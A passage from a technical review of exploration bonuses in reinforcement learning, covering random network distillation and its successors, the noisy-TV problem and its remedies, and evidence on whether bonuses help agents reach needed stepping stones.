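M(b) = ‖ξ*(b) − ξ(b)‖²

Selection favours the most novel individuals, as in ordinary novelty search. After each generation, the algorithm trains ξ on the new descriptors for a few steps, then discards the descriptors. It needs no archive because the weights of ξ encode past behaviour. The trainable network ξ has five layers and the fixed network has three, so that ξ can easily fit its target.

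Salehi and colleagues compared BR-NS with ordinary novelty search in a deceptive maze, using the robot's final position as the descriptor. Over 20 runs of each, both methods eventually reached every cell of a 6 × 6 grid, though BR-NS was slightly slower. Ordinary novelty search spread outwards through the maze, while BR-NS tended to jump from place to place. A random network doesn't preserve distances, so the behaviour with the largest error may not be far from known ones.

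Removing the archive matters more when descriptors are long. In practice, the archive needs a size limit to keep the search for neighbours fast, but a limit that is too low can cause cycling. Suppose an archive has room for two endpoints and drops the oldest. After visits to A, B and C, it has dropped A, so A counts as new again. The population can then return to A, B and C in turn without discovering anything new.

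To test this, Salehi and colleagues had a simulated four-legged robot walk through a large maze and described each path by 16 positions, or 32 numbers. They tracked the novelty of earlier populations as measured at later stages of the search. With archives of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 entries, this novelty fell at first and then rose, in one case above its initial value. With BR-NS it fluctuated but rose less, even though a network that trains only on the latest descriptors might also forget old ones. Calculating novelty with BR-NS took about a quarter as long as with the largest archive.

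However, less cycling didn't lead to better exploration. Every method solved the task within a hundred generations, and the search with the largest archive covered slightly more behaviours than BR-NS. Each setting had only three runs. The two experiments do show that the RND error can replace distance to an archive as a measure of novelty.

### RND as optimistic value learning

In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) interpret RND as a simple form of optimism in the face of uncertainty. The fixed network supplies a random guess about every state, and training cancels the guess wherever the agent has data. The remainder measures a state's local novelty. The network that predicts the intrinsic return then estimates how much novelty the agent can reach from that state. Adding this estimate to the predicted extrinsic return gives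 an optimistic value, much as Strehl and Littman's bonus does for a table of states.

Their own method, DEVOTE, keeps this structure and repairs three weaknesses:

- **The random function.** Small random networks are often almost linear over the relevant range of inputs. Two known points determine a straight line, so training at both ends of a gap also removes the error in the middle, where the agent has never been. DEVOTE uses sums of random cosine waves, which vary enough to stay unpredictable inside the gap.
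- **Mixed signals.** In earlier methods that add a random function to the value estimate, the function leaks into the estimate of the task's reward. DEVOTE learns the reward, the local novelty and the reachable novelty with separate losses.
- **Networks that stop adapting.** The most novel place keeps moving, and networks can gradually lose their ability to follow it. DEVOTE periodically mixes fresh random weights into the exploration policy and the network that estimates reachable novelty.

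Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the first repair on eight standard regression datasets, measuring how often the estimated uncertainty was higher for a poorly predicted unfamiliar input than for a familiar one. The average was 0.844 with the cosine functions and 0.749 with ordinary random networks, and guessing would give 0.5. They tested the third repair in a U-shaped maze, where an agent without resets stayed in the part it had already explored, while an agent with resets moved into the other arm.

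In full exploration tests, DEVOTE covered more of a spiral maze and of a running robot's possible velocities than any baseline, including RND, which failed in the spiral. It also earned the highest return on two robot tasks where the shaped reward led to a dead end. RND was the only baseline to solve the first, in which a walking robot has to go around a wall, but in the second, which involved lifting and placing a cube, it explored less than an agent with no bonus. The comparison somewhat favours DEVOTE, because Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose the scale of its cosine waves separately for each environment based on exploration performance. The experiments also used compact state descriptions, so they don't show that DEVOTE would beat RND on images.

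### Optimism before the first visit

Like a count bonus, RND rewards a new state only after the agent has reached it. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, add the bonus to the estimated value of an action before the agent chooses. Their method, VBE, creates several fixed random functions f_i(s, a) and trains a network g_i to match each one. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

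q(s, a) + c · max_i |g_i(s, a) − f_i(s, a)|

where q is the estimated extrinsic return and c sets the weight of the bonus. An action the agent has never tried usually has a large error, so the agent has a reason to try it.

If g_i trained directly on f_i, as RND's predictor does on its target, the error would disappear after a few tries, even if the action led to unexplored territory. VBE instead treats f_i as the value function of an invented reward:

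r_i = f_i(s, a) − γ f_i(s′, a′)

When g_i learns from this reward, its training target is r_i + γ g_i(s′, a′). Subtracting f_i(s, a) shows how far that target is from the correct value:

γ · (g_i(s′, a′) − f_i(s′, a′))

The error at the next state therefore propagates back to the action that leads there. If that error is 1 and γ is 0.99, the familiar action keeps an error of about 0.99 until the network has also learned what follows it.

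Wahab and colleagues tested this in DeepSea, a grid where the agent moves down one row per step and chooses only between left and right. With 50 rows, there are 1,275 reachable states. Over 10,000 episodes without reward, VBE visited all of them, while RND with the same Q-learning method largely stopped finding new states early on. A version of VBE that trained directly on the random functions did better than RND but didn't reach every state, which suggests that optimism before the first visit and carrying errors back to earlier states both help. RND explored more when combined with PPO, perhaps because PPO's policy stays random, but it still missed some states.

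VBE also learned fastest on four small control tasks. On six Atari games, with three runs each, it performed about as well as RND. Its agent chooses actions by comparing their estimated values, so VBE is harder to add to policy gradient methods than RND is. Wahab and colleagues suggest adding its bonus to the value estimates that guide a separate policy network, but did not test this.

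## The noisy-TV problem and its remedies

A novelty bonus should fade as the agent gets used to a place, but randomness can keep it going indefinitely. The standard example, which gives the noisy-TV problem its name, is a television showing static in a maze. No model can predict the next frame, so an agent that earns a bonus for prediction errors can collect it forever by standing in front of the screen. The agent then has a reason to stop looking for the stepping stones that the bonus was meant to lead it to.

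The simplest possible television shows a single number, +1 or −1, with equal probability each time the agent looks. A model that predicts the number p has an expected squared error of

½(1 − p)² + ½(−1 − p)² = 1 + p²

Training moves p to 0, where the error is 1, and it stays at 1 however long the agent watches. Suppose the maze also contains a lock whose mechanism the model can learn, with an error that starts at 4 and falls by 10% with each visit. The lock gives a larger bonus than the screen for the first 14 visits and a smaller one after that. The lock's bonuses add up to 40 over the whole of training, while the screen reaches that total in 40 steps and continues to give a bonus of 1 per step.

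### Two kinds of uncertainty

In the formula above, more data removes p² but can never remove the 1. Statisticians call the removable part epistemic uncertainty and the permanent part aleatoric uncertainty. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use a slightly finer division:

total error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the randomness of the outcome. Variance is how much the prediction depends on which experiences the model happened to train on. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of many models trained on different experiences, for instance because the network is too small. An exploring agent should look for high variance, because more experience reduces it, but the agent observes only the total prediction error.

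Bias can trap an agent even in an environment with no randomness. But Burda and colleagues note that even a perfect model would not solve the problem. If the bonus is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the outcome, a perfect model still leaves an average bonus equal to the entropy of the transition (ln 2, or about 0.69, for a fair coin). The agent will therefore seek out the most random transitions it can find.

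### An agent with a remote control

Burda and colleagues did not notice this problem in their games, so they tried to produce it by adding a television to their nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Curious agents typically mastered the maze without the television but learned drastically more slowly with it, whether the forward model used random features or features from an inverse model.

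When the experiment ran for long enough, however, some agents learned to reach the goal consistently. This is probably because the goal still adds to the return, so an agent that reaches it by chance often enough learns to go there despite the television. The thought experiment, in which the agent never leaves the screen, is therefore too pessimistic for an agent that also has a task reward.

Similar traps occur in environments where nobody added them on purpose. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through mazes, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves or enters a maze. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent trained only on curiosity, with inverse-model features, repeatedly drove in and out while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it could not predict. It covered much less of the maze, but its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared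 on top of the car, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, trained an ICM agent to navigate 3D mazes where it could also fire. The agent learned to fire persistently, which gave it a stream of interesting pictures.

### Which television defeats which bonus

Whether a bonus fails depends on two properties of the television: whether its pictures ever repeat, and whether the agent controls it.

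Savinov and colleagues imagine a TV remote control that brings up a random image from a fixed set. Suppose there are ten images. A forward model can never predict which one comes next, so its error persists. But after 1,000 channel changes the agent has seen each image about 100 times, and a count bonus of 1/√N has fallen to 0.1. The RND bonus fades too, because RND's predictor only has to match the target network's output for the current image, and it can learn all ten outputs.

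That protection weakens when the pictures don't repeat. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) defines the noisy TV as a screen that shows unique images forever. Every image has a count of 1, and RND's predictor always faces a new input. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* by adding an action that replaced the next frame with a patchwork of random photographs. RND did better than their own method when the noisy TV was absent, but much worse than their method when it was present. They concluded that RND remains vulnerable if the noisy TV has enough novel states.

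For the ICM, the agent's control over the noise matters more than the number of pictures. In the earlier maze with a randomly flickering lamp, the encoder could drop the lamp because it carried no information about the agent's action. If the agent instead has a switch that sets the lamp at random, then whenever the lamp changes between two observations, the agent must have pressed the switch. The inverse model now needs the lamp to infer the action, so the encoder has to represent it. The forward model receives the press as input but can't predict the result, so its loss stays at 0.125 per press.

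| Bonus | A few pictures in random order | New pictures without end | Does it matter who changes the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | Fades | Stays at full strength | No |
| Error in predicting the raw observation | Persists | Persists | No |
| ICM | Persists if the agent changes the picture | Persists if the agent changes the picture | Yes |
| RND | Fades | Fades slowly, if at all | No |

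*CIG* (2026) gives evidence for the last two rows. It added a television that responds to the agent's actions to three MiniGrid tasks, and successes fell to almost zero for RND, the ICM, and E3B, which learns its features as the ICM does. Only two methods, one of them the paper's own, still solved the tasks reasonably often. Both reward disagreement among several models, a remedy described below.

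Noise can also affect every observation instead of coming from one place. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) tested NovelD on the 16 × 16 DoorKey task with and without random noise (variance 0.1) in its input. NovelD did well without the noise but failed completely with it, as it had with the time counter in MiniHack, because no observation ever repeated.

### Paying for improvement

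In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress, the amount by which the model's error falls. On the ±1 screen, the error is 1 both before and after further training, so progress is zero. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* objected that such methods tend to require a lot of computation and are hard to scale.

Hou, An and Du (2025) propose a cheaper version in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, called learning progress monitoring (LPM). It uses a forward model and a second network g, the error model, which predicts how large the forward model's error was before its latest update. The bonus for taking action a after observation o is

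r_int = g(o, a) − ε(o′)

where ε(o′) is the error of the current forward model on the observation o′ that followed.

Comparing the new forward model with a saved copy of the old one on a single outcome can be misleading. Suppose an update moves the prediction for the ±1 screen from 0.5 to 0. The update improves the model, because the expected squared error drops from 1.25 to 1. But if the screen then happens to show +1, the old model's error is 0.25 and the new model's is 1, so the model appears to have got worse. The error model avoids this by supplying the old model's average error over many outcomes, 1.25.

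In practice, both g and ε are logarithms of the squared error, so the bonus measures relative improvement. Halving the error gives the same bonus whether it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.01 to 0.005. Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus is zero exactly when the model learned nothing from the latest data, and is otherwise at least proportional to the information gained. Their analysis assumes independent Gaussian noise, and they say it is difficult to tell how well the result holds without that assumption.

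### Disagreement among several models

Another approach is to train several forward models and reward the agent where their predictions differ. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five models with different starting weights, each trained on its own random sample of the agent's experience. For k models f_1 to f_k with the average prediction f̄, the bonus is

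r_int = (1/k) Σ_i ‖f_i(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

Early in training, five models might predict 0.8, −0.6, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.3 for the ±1 screen. Their average is 0 and the bonus, which is their variance, is about 0.24. With more data, all five predictions and the bonus approach 0, even though each model still has a squared error of about 1. If each model averages the outcomes in its sample, the variance after n observations is roughly 1/n. A television therefore attracts the agent only at first.

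Pathak and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. A good bonus should end up equal in both cases. Disagreement fell to almost zero for both, whereas prediction error stayed higher for the random transition. In Burda and colleagues' maze, the disagreement agent did about as well as a prediction-error agent when there was no television, and better when there was one. It also did better on Atari games in which the console repeated the previous action with probability one half at every step.

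The disagreement bonus can also be differentiated with respect to the chosen action, because it depends on that action and the models but not on what happens next. An algorithm can therefore use the bonus's gradient to adjust the policy directly, whereas an ordinary policy gradient uses only the reward's value. Pathak and colleagues used this direct method to train a real robot arm to handle objects on a table. After 700 interactions, the arm touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error with an ordinary policy gradient. The two trained policies differed in both the bonus and the training method, so this result does not show how much each contributed. The direct method works only over short horizons, because the models would otherwise have to predict many steps ahead.

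The main drawback of an ensemble is its size. The one used in *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had 26.5 million parameters, compared with 2.65 million for a single forward model.

### Subtracting the expected randomness

Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep a single forward model but have it predict its own uncertainty. For each number in the next observation, the network outputs a prediction μ and a variance σ². The loss for an outcome x is

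(x − μ)² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) · log σ²

A large variance makes the first term smaller and the second term larger, so the network gains nothing by always claiming to be unsure. With λ = 1, the best variance is the average squared error. The bonus is the squared error minus the predicted variance, averaged over all the numbers in the observation:

r_int = (x − μ)² − η · σ²

On the ±1 screen, a trained network predicts μ = 0 and σ² = 1, so the bonus is 0 when η = 1. The experiments in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* used η = 2, which would make the bonus −1 on this screen and drive the agent away from it.

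This worked well in their tests. In MiniGrid mazes with four and six rooms, they added an action that scrambled about half of the next observation. This action greatly reduced how many states an agent with an ordinary prediction-error bonus visited, but it hardly affected their own agent. In Bank Heist, the correction freed the agent from the trap and it drove through more of the maze, though it scored poorly.

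The variance estimate can't separate randomness from ignorance as cleanly as the formula suggests. While μ is still 0.5, the average squared error on the ±1 screen is 1.25, so a variance that fits the data perfectly would cancel the learnable 0.25 along with the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that a clean subtraction isn't guaranteed. They also warn that variance estimates can be unreliable on unfamiliar data, which is where an exploring agent needs them.

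### The remedies side by side

Hou and colleagues compared LPM with the other remedies. On the handwritten digits, LPM's bonus reached zero for both random and predictable transitions after about 150 steps. The variance-corrected bonus took about 400 steps, and until then its size differed between the two.

The next experiment used MountainCar, a task with only two state variables, position and velocity, and measured what percentage of 100 regions of the state space each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers.

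| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Temporal distance | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Error with inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

LPM's coverage fell least when noise was added, but its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version was only six points, from five runs each, and LPM's results varied by about 15 points. Without noise, the ensemble covered clearly more, so rewarding learning progress seems to reduce exploration somewhat in environments that have no television to avoid. The variance correction did poorly even without noise, unlike in its designers' tests. Each team tested its own method against its rivals, so some of the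 difference may come from how much effort went into tuning each method.

LPM reached an average of 1,348 of the 2,176 places in a 3D maze across three versions: one without noise, one with a wall of static, and one with an idle action that brought up random photographs. This was 7.6% more than the next best method. When a similar noisy action was added to three Atari games, LPM's score fell by 3.9% and 4.7% in two and rose by 0.3% in the third. Another method had the highest score on Space Invaders without noise but lost its entire score when the noise was added.

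According to Hou and colleagues, LPM needs about as much computation as the variance correction and much less than an ensemble. It gives no bonus until it has filled the buffer of recent errors used to train its error model.

### Counting the steps between observations

Savinov and colleagues gave their agent a bonus only for observations more than a few steps away from those it had already seen in the episode. The agent stores observations in memory, and a trained network estimates whether the current one is within a few steps of any of them. Each picture on the television is one button press away from the last, so changing the channel earns no bonus. In randomly generated mazes with a very sparse reward, this agent reached the goal at least twice as often as an ICM agent. With no task reward, it covered at least four times as much ground as the ICM agent.

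More recent bonuses that use time in related ways have a mixed record. The one in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* still worked under the noise that made NovelD fail. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that its agent covered an entire 256 × 256 grid that contained a noisy region. But when Hou and colleagues tried a temporal-distance bonus on the handwritten digits, it kept favouring the random transitions. That test is somewhat unfair, because the digits come in isolated pairs and not in longer sequences where temporal distance would be meaningful. However, the same bonus also lost about a third of its coverage in the MountainCar test, which does not have this flaw. These methods also have to learn the distances from experience and compare each observation with a memory.

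### Exploring towards a known goal

An agent that is given a goal state may not need a novelty bonus. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies SGCRL, an algorithm that receives a description of the goal state and no reward. It learns similar vectors for states that are close together in time, and its policy heads for states whose vectors resemble the goal's. At first, nearly every state's vector does. Training reduces the resemblance for states where the agent has searched without finding the goal, so the agent moves on to others.

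One experiment compared SGCRL with PPO plus an RND bonus in a four-room maze. In the noisy version, one room had an extra coordinate that took a random value at every step.

| | SGCRL | PPO with RND |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without noise | 98% | 90% |
| Fall in success rate with noise | about 8% | about 11% |
| Share of cells visited without noise | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Share of cells visited with noise | 0.36 | 0.91 |

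The noise had little effect on how often either agent reached the goal, but it greatly changed how they spent their time. The RND agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy room, and continued to do so after it had found the goal. Its coverage of 0.91 is weak evidence of good exploration, because the noise had increased the number of cells from 121 to 371, and most of the additional cells differed only in the random coordinate.

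SGCRL had an advantage because it could use a description of the goal to guide the agent from the start, while PPO got no information from the task reward until the agent reached the goal. SGCRL's robustness is of little help on tasks where nobody can describe the goal state in advance.

### Useless detail that the agent can learn

Bastankhah and colleagues also tested a distraction with no randomness. They added a third dimension to the maze in which the agent could move freely but didn't need to, because the start and the goal were both at height zero. The RND agent visited about 65% of the 1,331 cells and SGCRL about 40%. An agent that stayed at height zero would have visited at most 9%.

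Learning progress, disagreement and the variance correction would not remove this distraction, because all three filter out what the model cannot learn, and the agent's height is easy to learn. They would reward the agent for exploring the third dimension until the model had learned it. This would not take long in a small maze, but it could take very long in a world with a lot to learn.

Some details of an environment are not random but are still very hard to predict. Pathak and colleagues describe a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. Predicting where each key will land is so difficult that a prediction-error bonus could keep the arm busy indefinitely. A disagreement bonus would fade if all the models converged on the same rough prediction, but it would continue to reward playing with the keys if the models kept improving at different rates. A learning-progress bonus would reward every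 small improvement.

An agent needs some information about the task to recognise such detail as useless, and the task reward is one possible source. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* rewards errors in predicting the return instead of the next observation, so a television can trap the agent only if what it shows affects the return. But before the agent has found any reward, the return doesn't indicate which details will matter later, such as whether the keys are a distraction or one of them opens the door to the next room.

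## Whether bonuses supply missing stepping stones

An agent that avoids every noisy television can still visit many unfamiliar places without finding the ones its task requires. Whether a bonus supplies the missing stepping stones also depends on what the term means. It can refer to at least three things:

- a state the agent has reached, from which it can go further
- a skill held in the policy's weights, which the agent can use again later
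- a set of parameters from which the next improvement is only a small change away

In the small maze, the west end of the corridor is such a state. An agent has the corresponding skill if it can walk there and turn north whenever it needs to. Two networks with this skill can still differ as starting points. A slight change to one network's weights might make the agent turn east at the top of the passage, while the other network might need many changes at once to do the same.

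On some tasks, bonuses clearly bring agents to states they would otherwise miss. There is less evidence that bonuses build up skills, and almost none that they lead to promising parameters.

### What each method judges and remembers

| | Novelty search | Bonus with a policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| What can be novel | A whole episode, summarised by its descriptor | A single state or transition |
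| What the method remembers | An archive of descriptors and a population of networks | Visit counts or a predictor's weights, and one policy |
| How many agents search | A population of different networks | Usually one network, often in many copies of the game |
| How the reward moves | Novelty falls as similar behaviour accumulates, and the task reward plays no part | The bonus falls with visits, while the task reward stays the same |

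Scoring single states gives more detailed feedback. If an agent explores 20 new squares and then walks back to the start, a descriptor that records only its final position misses the whole trip, whereas a bonus rewards every new square. But a state bonus doesn't reward a new combination of familiar states, such as fetching a key and then walking to a door when the agent has often visited both places separately.

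Neither method reliably preserves skills. The archive in novelty search stores descriptors, not networks, so a skill survives only as long as some member of the population has it. In gradient training, learning about new places can overwrite what the network learned in old ones. Running 128 copies of a game doesn't prevent this, because the same network plays all of them. Archive methods such as Mhammedi and Cohan's search avoid the problem by restarting the game from saved states, so the agent never needs to know how to get back to them.

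The two methods differ most in how they treat parameters. Novelty search keeps a network's descendants if they behave in new ways, so it favours evolvable networks, as Doncieux and colleagues found. A policy gradient identifies the small change that raises the expected reward now, and does not favour networks that will be easy to improve later. Evolution strategies fall in between, because they maximise the average score of many perturbed copies and so favour parameters whose neighbours also score well.

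### A detour that loses its appeal

Because the task reward stays the same while the bonus fades, an agent has limited time to find what lies beyond a detour. Suppose that an agent at a fork can collect a nearby reward of 0.1 or take a detour through 20 unfamiliar states. Somewhere past the end of the detour is a reward of 1 that the agent has never found. Each state on the detour gives a bonus of 0.05/√n on its nth visit, and the nearby route no longer gives any. Ignoring discounting, the nth pass along the detour earns

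20 × 0.05/√n = 1/√n

The first pass earns 1, the 25th earns 0.2 and the 100th earns 0.1, the same as the nearby reward. The agent therefore has about 100 passes to find the far reward. If each pass has a 1% chance of finding it, the agent has a 63% chance of succeeding in that time. If each pass has a 0.1% chance, the agent's chance of success is less than 10%. Doubling the bonus would allow 400 passes, while a bonus that shrank as 1/n would allow only ten.

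If a fraction q of passes reach the far reward, the detour is worth 1/√n + q. Once the bonus has faded, the detour beats the nearby reward only if the agent has learned to reach the far reward on more than one pass in ten, so finding it once isn't enough. A hundred passes may not give the agent many chances to learn. If 16 copies of the game share the visit counts and all take the detour, they use up the 100 passes in about six episodes each.

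Novelty search has no such deadline because it does not use the reward of 0.1, so a robot that stops at this nearby reward has only reached another familiar endpoint.

The agent also has to take the detour in the first place. Let p be the probability that it does, and suppose that training adjusts this probability through a single parameter z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The expected return J then changes with z by

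dJ/dz = p(1 − p) × (return of the detour − return of the nearby route)

On the first pass, the difference in returns is 0.9. If the agent takes the detour half the time, the gradient is 0.225. If it takes the detour once in a thousand episodes, the gradient is 0.0009, which is 250 times smaller. These gradients are averages, and at the lower rate a batch of 64 episodes has a 94% chance of including no detours. All 64 episodes then earn 0.1 and the update is zero, however large the bonus on the detour is.

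A bonus helps most once the agent has started to enter the detour. Suppose the agent turns back with probability one half at each state. It then gets through all 20 states about once in a million attempts, so a reward at the far end would almost never affect training. With the bonus, an episode that reaches the third state earns more than one that stops at the second, so each update can make the agent go a little further.

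### Where Atari agents lacked the right states

If bonuses work by bringing agents to states they would otherwise miss, they should help mainly on tasks where ordinary exploration misses important states. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested this on 60 Atari games. They combined each bonus with Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent, and compared the results with ε-greedy exploration, which usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one.

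On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and pseudo-counts scored far more than ε-greedy. On the other six games that researchers had classed as hard to explore because of sparse rewards, the bonuses made no visible difference overall, and on Gravitar ε-greedy did significantly better. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped on a few and hurt about as much on others. The table gives some of the scores after 50 million frames. Its pseudo-counts use the density model from Bellemare and colleagues.

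| Game | ε-greedy | RND | Pseudo-counts | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 1,161 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 3,332 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 320 | 949 | 12,156 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 951 |
| Pitfall! | −4 | −4 | −14 | −13 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 2,087 | 6,505 | 5,840 |

Tuning the bonuses on easier games didn't change the overall result. Neither did training for a billion frames, although RND continued to improve on Montezuma's Revenge.

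Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of a bonus's benefit. Rainbow stores its experience and replays important transitions more often, so it can learn from a rare success without having to repeat it. They also point out that some games were labeled hard because an older agent failed at them with ε-greedy exploration. Rainbow now does well in those games, so it no longer lacks the states it needs. In Pitfall!, however, every method scored about zero, so the stepping stones were still missing and none of the bonuses supplied them.

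These results strongly suggest that bonuses should not be judged by Montezuma's Revenge alone. They are weaker evidence about policy gradient methods, which usually discard their experience after each update and so cannot keep learning from a rare success by replaying it, as Rainbow does.

### When exploring costs something

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) reports a more direct test with PPO. In its MysteryPath task, the agent must follow an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent can learn from its mistakes. It has 128 steps to reach the goal, which earns a reward of 1.

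They then discouraged exploration by subtracting 1/128 from the reward for each step off the path. An agent that had already learned the path would never incur this penalty, so the best route was unchanged. But an agent still looking for the path could improve its reward most easily by no longer exploring. Without a bonus, every agent learned to stay on squares it had found to be safe, and none reached the goal. The table gives success rates, averaged over ten runs, for several types of network that differ in how they remember earlier observations.

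| Network | No penalty, no bonus | Penalty, no bonus | Penalty with E3B | Penalty with NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

This is good evidence that a bonus can get a policy gradient agent out of a dead end created by the reward. Each agent was trained in the same way with and without the bonus, so the comparison doesn't confound novelty with the number of policies, as the trap experiment with NS-ES does. E3B's bonus resets every episode, so it doesn't run out, unlike the bonus in the detour example. NovelD's bonus can fade because its size depends on how unfamiliar an observation is across all of training.

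The bonus didn't need to be larger than the penalty. E3B's bonus was 2.6 times the penalty per step and NovelD's only 0.3 times, yet GatedDeltaNet did equally well with both. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonus works by breaking the stagnation. A simpler explanation may be that agents also earn the bonus on new squares along the path, where there is no penalty.

In another version of the task, which resembles the fork with a nearby reward, the agent earned a tiny reward for returning to squares it had already visited. Without a bonus, the success rates of all the networks with memory fell to between 0.02 and 0.07. Adding the E3B bonus brought RetNet back up to 0.55 and GatedDeltaNet to 0.62.

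Rewarding the right steps directly worked even better. When agents earned 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, RetNet succeeded 75% of the time without a bonus and 61% with E3B. NovelD interfered less and raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate from 67% to 82%. So a bonus can partly replace a designer's knowledge of the stepping stones, but it can also distract an agent that already gets useful guidance.

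### Which novelty leads somewhere

Bonuses also differ in which states they lead the agent to. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used evolutionary search on two tasks to tune an intrinsic reward for four generic events: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing something. On a third task, with a key and a locked door, PPO learned better with this reward than with an episodic novelty bonus or no bonus, but it still solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs.

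A hand-designed reward solved it in all 20. That reward singled out picking up the key and opening the locked door, so its designer had already identified the stepping stones. The comparison is imperfect because the hand-designed reward also becomes available again over time for every type of event, while the searched reward does so only for new views. On a task where the hand-designed reward used generic events too, the searched reward did better, but it had an advantage because that task was one of those used to tune it.

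The layout of the environment also matters. In *Merits of curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and Brea simulated agents with six kinds of intrinsic reward in randomly generated environments of 100 states. The agents received no task reward and planned with a model they built of their environment. On average, agents that sought information gain, meaning large changes to their model, discovered all the states fastest. Agents that sought rarely visited states spread their visits most evenly.

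These rankings changed with the layout. In one experiment, the environment had a small trap that was easy to enter, and its other states formed either a line or a branching tree. Novelty was among the best rewards for discovering states along the line but among the worst in the tree. Gruaz and colleagues suggest that a novelty-seeking agent sometimes returns to a fairly unfamiliar state it knows how to reach instead of trying a new action that would open up another branch. An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result in every type of environment. It would be a sensible default when the layout is unknown, though these small planning problems are very different from deep reinforcement learning.

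An agent can even maximise its bonus by skipping the most useful state. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently blanks the display. It can instead keep the display on and watch random digits and colours, which follow a known rule and reveal nothing about the alarm.

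If the run lasts at least 64 steps, the policies with the highest return from a count bonus provably never inspect the machine. The count bonus fades in both modes, but more slowly when the observations are varied. Rewarding surprising observations has the same result. An agent that inspects the machine can still work out what sort of digits the display would have shown, but an agent that skips the inspection can't recover the answer by waiting, because an alarm that has stayed silent could still ring later.

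The example is artificial, but it shows that a stepping stone can be a single uneventful observation that leads to less novelty afterwards. Viteri and colleagues compare only policies that maximise the bonus exactly. An agent in training tries many other policies and might inspect the machine by chance, although the bonus would then train it to stop.

### Returning to a place that was useless before

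Some states become useful only after the agent has found something elsewhere. *Deep Curiosity Search* (Stanton and Clune, 2018) gives the example of a hallway with a locked door at the end and a key in another part of the environment. An agent might explore the hallway thoroughly before it finds the key. By then a lifetime bonus for the hallway has faded, so the agent has little reason to go back and may never learn to open the door. An episodic bonus would still reward the agent for visiting the hallway in every new game.

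The argument assumes that the bonus treats the hallway as the same state whether or not the agent has the key. If the count includes what the agent is carrying, the hallway with the key is a new state and earns the full bonus. Tang and colleagues' handwritten hash for Montezuma's Revenge can avoid the problem this way because it included the state of a few objects, but the designer has to know which objects matter.

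To test episodic novelty, Stanton and Clune divided the screen of each Atari game into a grid and gave the agent a bonus the first time it touched each square in an episode. The agent also received a map of the squares it had visited. They trained it with A2C, a policy gradient method, for 640 million frames. On Montezuma's Revenge, it reached a median of 3,500 points over 25 runs, and the best agent explored 15 rooms.

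Two agents with lifetime pseudo-counts had scored 3,439 and about 3,705, so the result doesn't show that lifetime novelty makes agents neglect important places. The comparison is also confounded because the episodic agent's bonus used positions read from the console's memory, the agents used different learning algorithms, and only the episodic agent had a map. Removing the map lowered that agent's score on Montezuma's Revenge, though not to the level of A2C without a bonus. Testing the hypothesis would require running the same agent with the same grid, resetting the grid after every game in one condition and never in the other.

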